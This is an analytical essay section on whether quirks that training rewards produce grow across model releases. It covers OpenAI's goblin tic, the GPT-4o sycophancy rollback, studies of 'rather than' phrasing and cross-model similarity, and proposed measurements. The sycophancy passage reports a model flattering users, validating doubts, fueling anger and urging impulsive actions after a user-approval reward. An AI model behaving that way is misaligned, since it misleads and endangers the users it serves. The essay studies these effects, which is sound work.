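Companies replace their models every few months, and a new model can inherit habits from the old one through reused outputs, carried-over weights or users' ratings. If repeated training causes exaggeration in real products, some traits should become stronger from one release to the next. Companies seldom publish the figures needed to check this, but OpenAI has described two cases in some detail, including the goblins mentioned in the first section.

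### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

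The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI could see where it was concentrated. The system prompt for Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained only part of this, so OpenAI examined the rewards used in the model's reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined, though OpenAI does not say how much higher.

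This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the style transferred from Nerdy training to the model's ordinary answers.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, although it never had a Nerdy option. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

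OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the mentions back.

### The loop that OpenAI inferred

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps, but its evidence is much stronger for the first three than for the last two.

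| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A reward favors playful style | OpenAI designed the reward to do this |
| Some of the rewarded answers contain the tic | Creature answers scored higher in 76.2% of datasets |
| The tic becomes more common in answers written during training | OpenAI measured the rise with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Developers reuse such answers for supervised fine-tuning | GPT-5.5's data contained creature words, but OpenAI gives no count and doesn't say who wrote the examples |
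| The next model produces the tic more readily | Mentions rose with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI reports no test of whether the fine-tuning data caused this |

If we count each release as a round, the goblins were amplified as well as exaggerated. But the reward could have caused the whole increase without any reuse of outputs, if OpenAI applied it again or gave it more weight in later models. Carried-over weights could also have contributed, since continual DPO amplified traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments, but OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 started from GPT-5.4's weights. The counts also come from live traffic, so they depend partly on what users asked about.

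The case is good evidence that a narrow reward can change a model's answers everywhere. It also suggests a plausible mechanism for recursion through generated data, and creature words appear where that mechanism would need them, but the case includes no measurement of their effect.

### Flattery after one update

A year earlier, a different reward had changed GPT-4o much faster. OpenAI finished releasing an update on April 25, 2025, and began rolling it back three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

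The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published earlier that week, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

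A modest change in weighting can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary reward and gains 2 points on user feedback. If the weights are 80% and 20%, flattery costs 0.4 points overall. At 60% and 40%, it earns 0.2. With $\beta=0.2$ in the RLHF formula, the first mixture divides the odds of flattery by about 7.4, and the second multiplies them by about 2.7. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights.)

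OpenAI's usual tests didn't detect the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for launch measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals. Its user trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they partly measured the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to get.

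Users were rating a model's own outputs, which is a form of curation, so this case supports the view that selection can push a trait too far. But the jump in sycophancy followed a change in the rewards and happened in a single update. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that sycophancy had been building up through earlier models' outputs. Sycophancy scores for previous versions of GPT-4o could have shown whether it had, but OpenAI says its deployment evaluations did not track sycophancy.

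### "Rather than" and "not X but Y"

Many readers have noticed that models often define things by what they are not. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted constructions such as "not X but Y" in texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude and in human texts from seven genres. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people 14.9 times. In informal questions and answers, the models used them 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. The other five genres showed no significant difference. Boggia acknowledges that neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for running seven tests, and the human speeches were at least a century old.

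Boggia proposes that the two main causes are promotional writing in the pretraining data and preference training that rewards confident phrasing. A third, weaker cause might be that models write from left to right and can't go back to delete a clumsy start. The study doesn't measure any of these causes, and it doesn't compare base models with their tuned versions or releases with their successors.

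In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing releases. They gave three OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 language processing papers from 2019 and asked for a full paper on each. The table gives uses per 1,000 words.

| Source | "Rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
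| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |

The large jump occurred between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the study tested none of the releases in between. GPT-4o also wrote less than a quarter of the length requested, so its papers are not fully comparable. The increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol looks more gradual, but OpenAI could have changed anything in its training between the two.

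The table also shows that counting a single phrase can wrongly suggest a habit is fading. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers in response to a critical review, its use of "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, but its use of "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77.

Zamaraeva and colleagues did measure some possible causes:

- **Raters' preferences.** In two datasets of human choices, the odds of preferring an answer were 24% and 37% higher if it contained "rather than", after adjusting for length. In two datasets judged by models, the figures were 9% higher and no clear difference. These are correlations, because the answers differed in other ways too.
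- **Reward models.** Four reward models gave a sentence a higher score with its "rather than" clause than with another clause of the same length. All four came from one family.
- **Instructions to be honest.** Models told to be honest had 15% higher odds of using the phrase than models told to be helpful. The dataset's creators had assigned the instructions at random, so the instruction itself caused the difference.

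Companies' preference training may have turned these mild preferences into a strong habit, but this is only a conjecture. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used the phrase no more often after preference training and reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, which counts against a simple version of the conjecture.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in Mandarin. Five commercial models used the equivalent of "not X, but Y" between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often as people. Of 307 classified uses, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, for example because nobody had suggested X. In five families of open models, the construction was more common after supervised fine-tuning than before it. In the two families with a DPO stage, one of them Tülu 3, it became more common still after that stage. Even so, ten of the twelve open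 models used it less than people did, so the excess in commercial models must come from something that the open ones largely lack.

The English study also suggests how raters could keep rewarding a phrase that readers dislike. Raters judge one answer at a time, whereas irritation depends on how often the phrase comes up. One annotator found 11.5% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying. If each use has that chance independently, a text with $k$ uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

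$$1-(1-0.115)^k$$

This is 22% for two uses and 62% for eight, the average in a 2026 paper. The two annotators seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, so a rating of any single use would be weak evidence of how another reader would react to the whole text.

### Similar answers from different companies

If companies train on one another's outputs, their models should become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compared the answers using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The average similarity between answers from two different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Some answers also shared wording. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone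 with our".

These figures are hard to interpret without a good baseline. Answers to different prompts had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but two descriptions of iPhone cases will resemble each other whoever writes them. Human answers to the same prompts would be a more informative comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some of the effect remains. They dispute the study's best-known example, the claim that the models' metaphors for time fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver, but they do not settle whether the wider effect is real.

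Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination from generated data as possible causes, but could not test either because companies keep their training details private. Models trained separately on the same human-written web pages would also give similar answers, so a single survey can't show recursion, however similar the answers are. It would be stronger evidence if two companies' models became more alike after one began training on the other's outputs.

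### The route back through people

Generated text can also return to training data under a person's name. In actual papers on language processing, Zamaraeva and colleagues found "rather than" about seven times as often in 2026 as in 2019, and they expect future models to learn from these papers. Claude drafted parts of their own paper, and they then removed ten uses of "rather than" that it had introduced. Such editing could reduce the amount of generated phrasing that reaches later models, but other authors seem to do less of it. Among 2026 papers with several public versions, the phrase was slightly more common in the latest version than in the first.

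Such counts can't separate people who use models from people whose own writing has changed. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, isolated the effect of a writing tool on the petition site Change.org. The site released a petition-drafting tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before releasing it in Australia, so the researchers compared how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia.

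Access to the tool made the median petition 54 words (49%) longer. The average similarity between petitions rose by 23%, from 0.240 to 0.296. Short verbs such as "stop" and "let" had been the most common in petition titles, but words such as "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. The researchers estimate that models wrote over half of the petitions by users with access. Independent raters found petitions from users with access better written and more persuasive on average, but access did not make petitions more likely to attract a comment or ten signatures.

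This experiment gives the best evidence here of a causal effect on published text, and it fits the growing similarity that Dolezal and colleagues found across the web. It does not show that people adopted the model's vocabulary as their own. Unscripted speech would be a better test, because people talking freely can't paste in a draft. Whether people adopted the vocabulary or pasted it in matters less for training, because a developer who collects petitions as human data would get the model's habits either way. If people did adopt those habits, even a perfect detector of generated text could not remove them.

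### When rewriting adds variety

Model rewriting doesn't always make texts more alike. In *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) simulated the effect of such rewriting on Danish news, using 104,761 articles published online in 2022. They replaced some of the articles with model-written versions and measured how similar the articles about each event were.

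The result depended on how varied the original coverage was. Danish outlets often reuse text from the news agency Ritzau, so the average similarity among human articles was 0.79 when agency stories were included. Rewriting made this coverage more diverse, as we would expect when the alternative is near copying. Without the agency stories, similarity started at 0.70, and diversity fell as rewrites of a single source replaced more of the articles, but rose when models combined several sources. The pattern was broadly the same for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout.

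The additional diversity came mostly from wording. The rewritten articles had fewer names and numbers than human-written ones and left out far more facts than they added. Their sentiment was also more extreme. News coverage can therefore become more varied while losing rare content and taking on an exaggerated tone, which is another reason to measure the three changes separately.

This was a simulation with one round of rewriting, and none of the models trained on the results. It is evidence against the assumption that every use of a model makes content more uniform, but it doesn't show what would happen if later models trained on the rewritten news. One concern is that a model trained only on the rewrites could not recover the missing names and numbers.

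### What to measure at each release

Growth in exaggerated content from one release to the next is necessary evidence of a recursive effect but isn't sufficient, because companies also change their rewards, data and prompts. To isolate the effect of reused outputs, a company would have to train versions of the next model with and without those outputs, and with and without the reward suspected of causing the growth.

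In the first section's example, a reward raised the share of answers opening with a compliment from 20% to 65%. Suppose the next model starts from fresh weights, and if the company fine-tunes it on old outputs, it learns to copy them perfectly.

| Training of the next model | If only the reward matters | If reused outputs matter too |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward, old outputs reused | 65% | 93% |
| Same reward, old outputs removed | 65% | 65% |
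| Reward removed, old outputs reused | 20% | 65% |
| Both removed | 20% | 20% |

The first and third rows distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI's remedy for the goblins corresponds to the last row, where both explanations predict the same result, so the goblins' disappearance from later models would not show whether the loop existed. If the weights carry over between releases, OpenAI would also need a comparison with a model trained from scratch.

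Outsiders can't run these versions, but they could track the trait itself by giving every release the same prompts under the same settings, counting a whole family of related expressions, and comparing the results with human writing in the same genre. Tracking common constructions takes little text. GPT-6 Sol's first drafts of the 200 papers contained about 2,300 uses of "rather than", enough to detect a change of around 10% between releases. Tracking a rare word such as "goblin" would take far more text.

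The company would still have to disclose when it changed a reward and which earlier models had written its training data. With that information, a trait that kept growing while the rewards stayed the same would point to recursion, and a trait that jumped once and then leveled off would point to a reward change.

These measurements have to start early, because old models become unavailable. Zamaraeva and colleagues could not include a Claude model from the same period as GPT-4o because the interface they used no longer supported Claude 3 or 3.5. Saving a standard set of outputs on the day of each release would avoid this problem.
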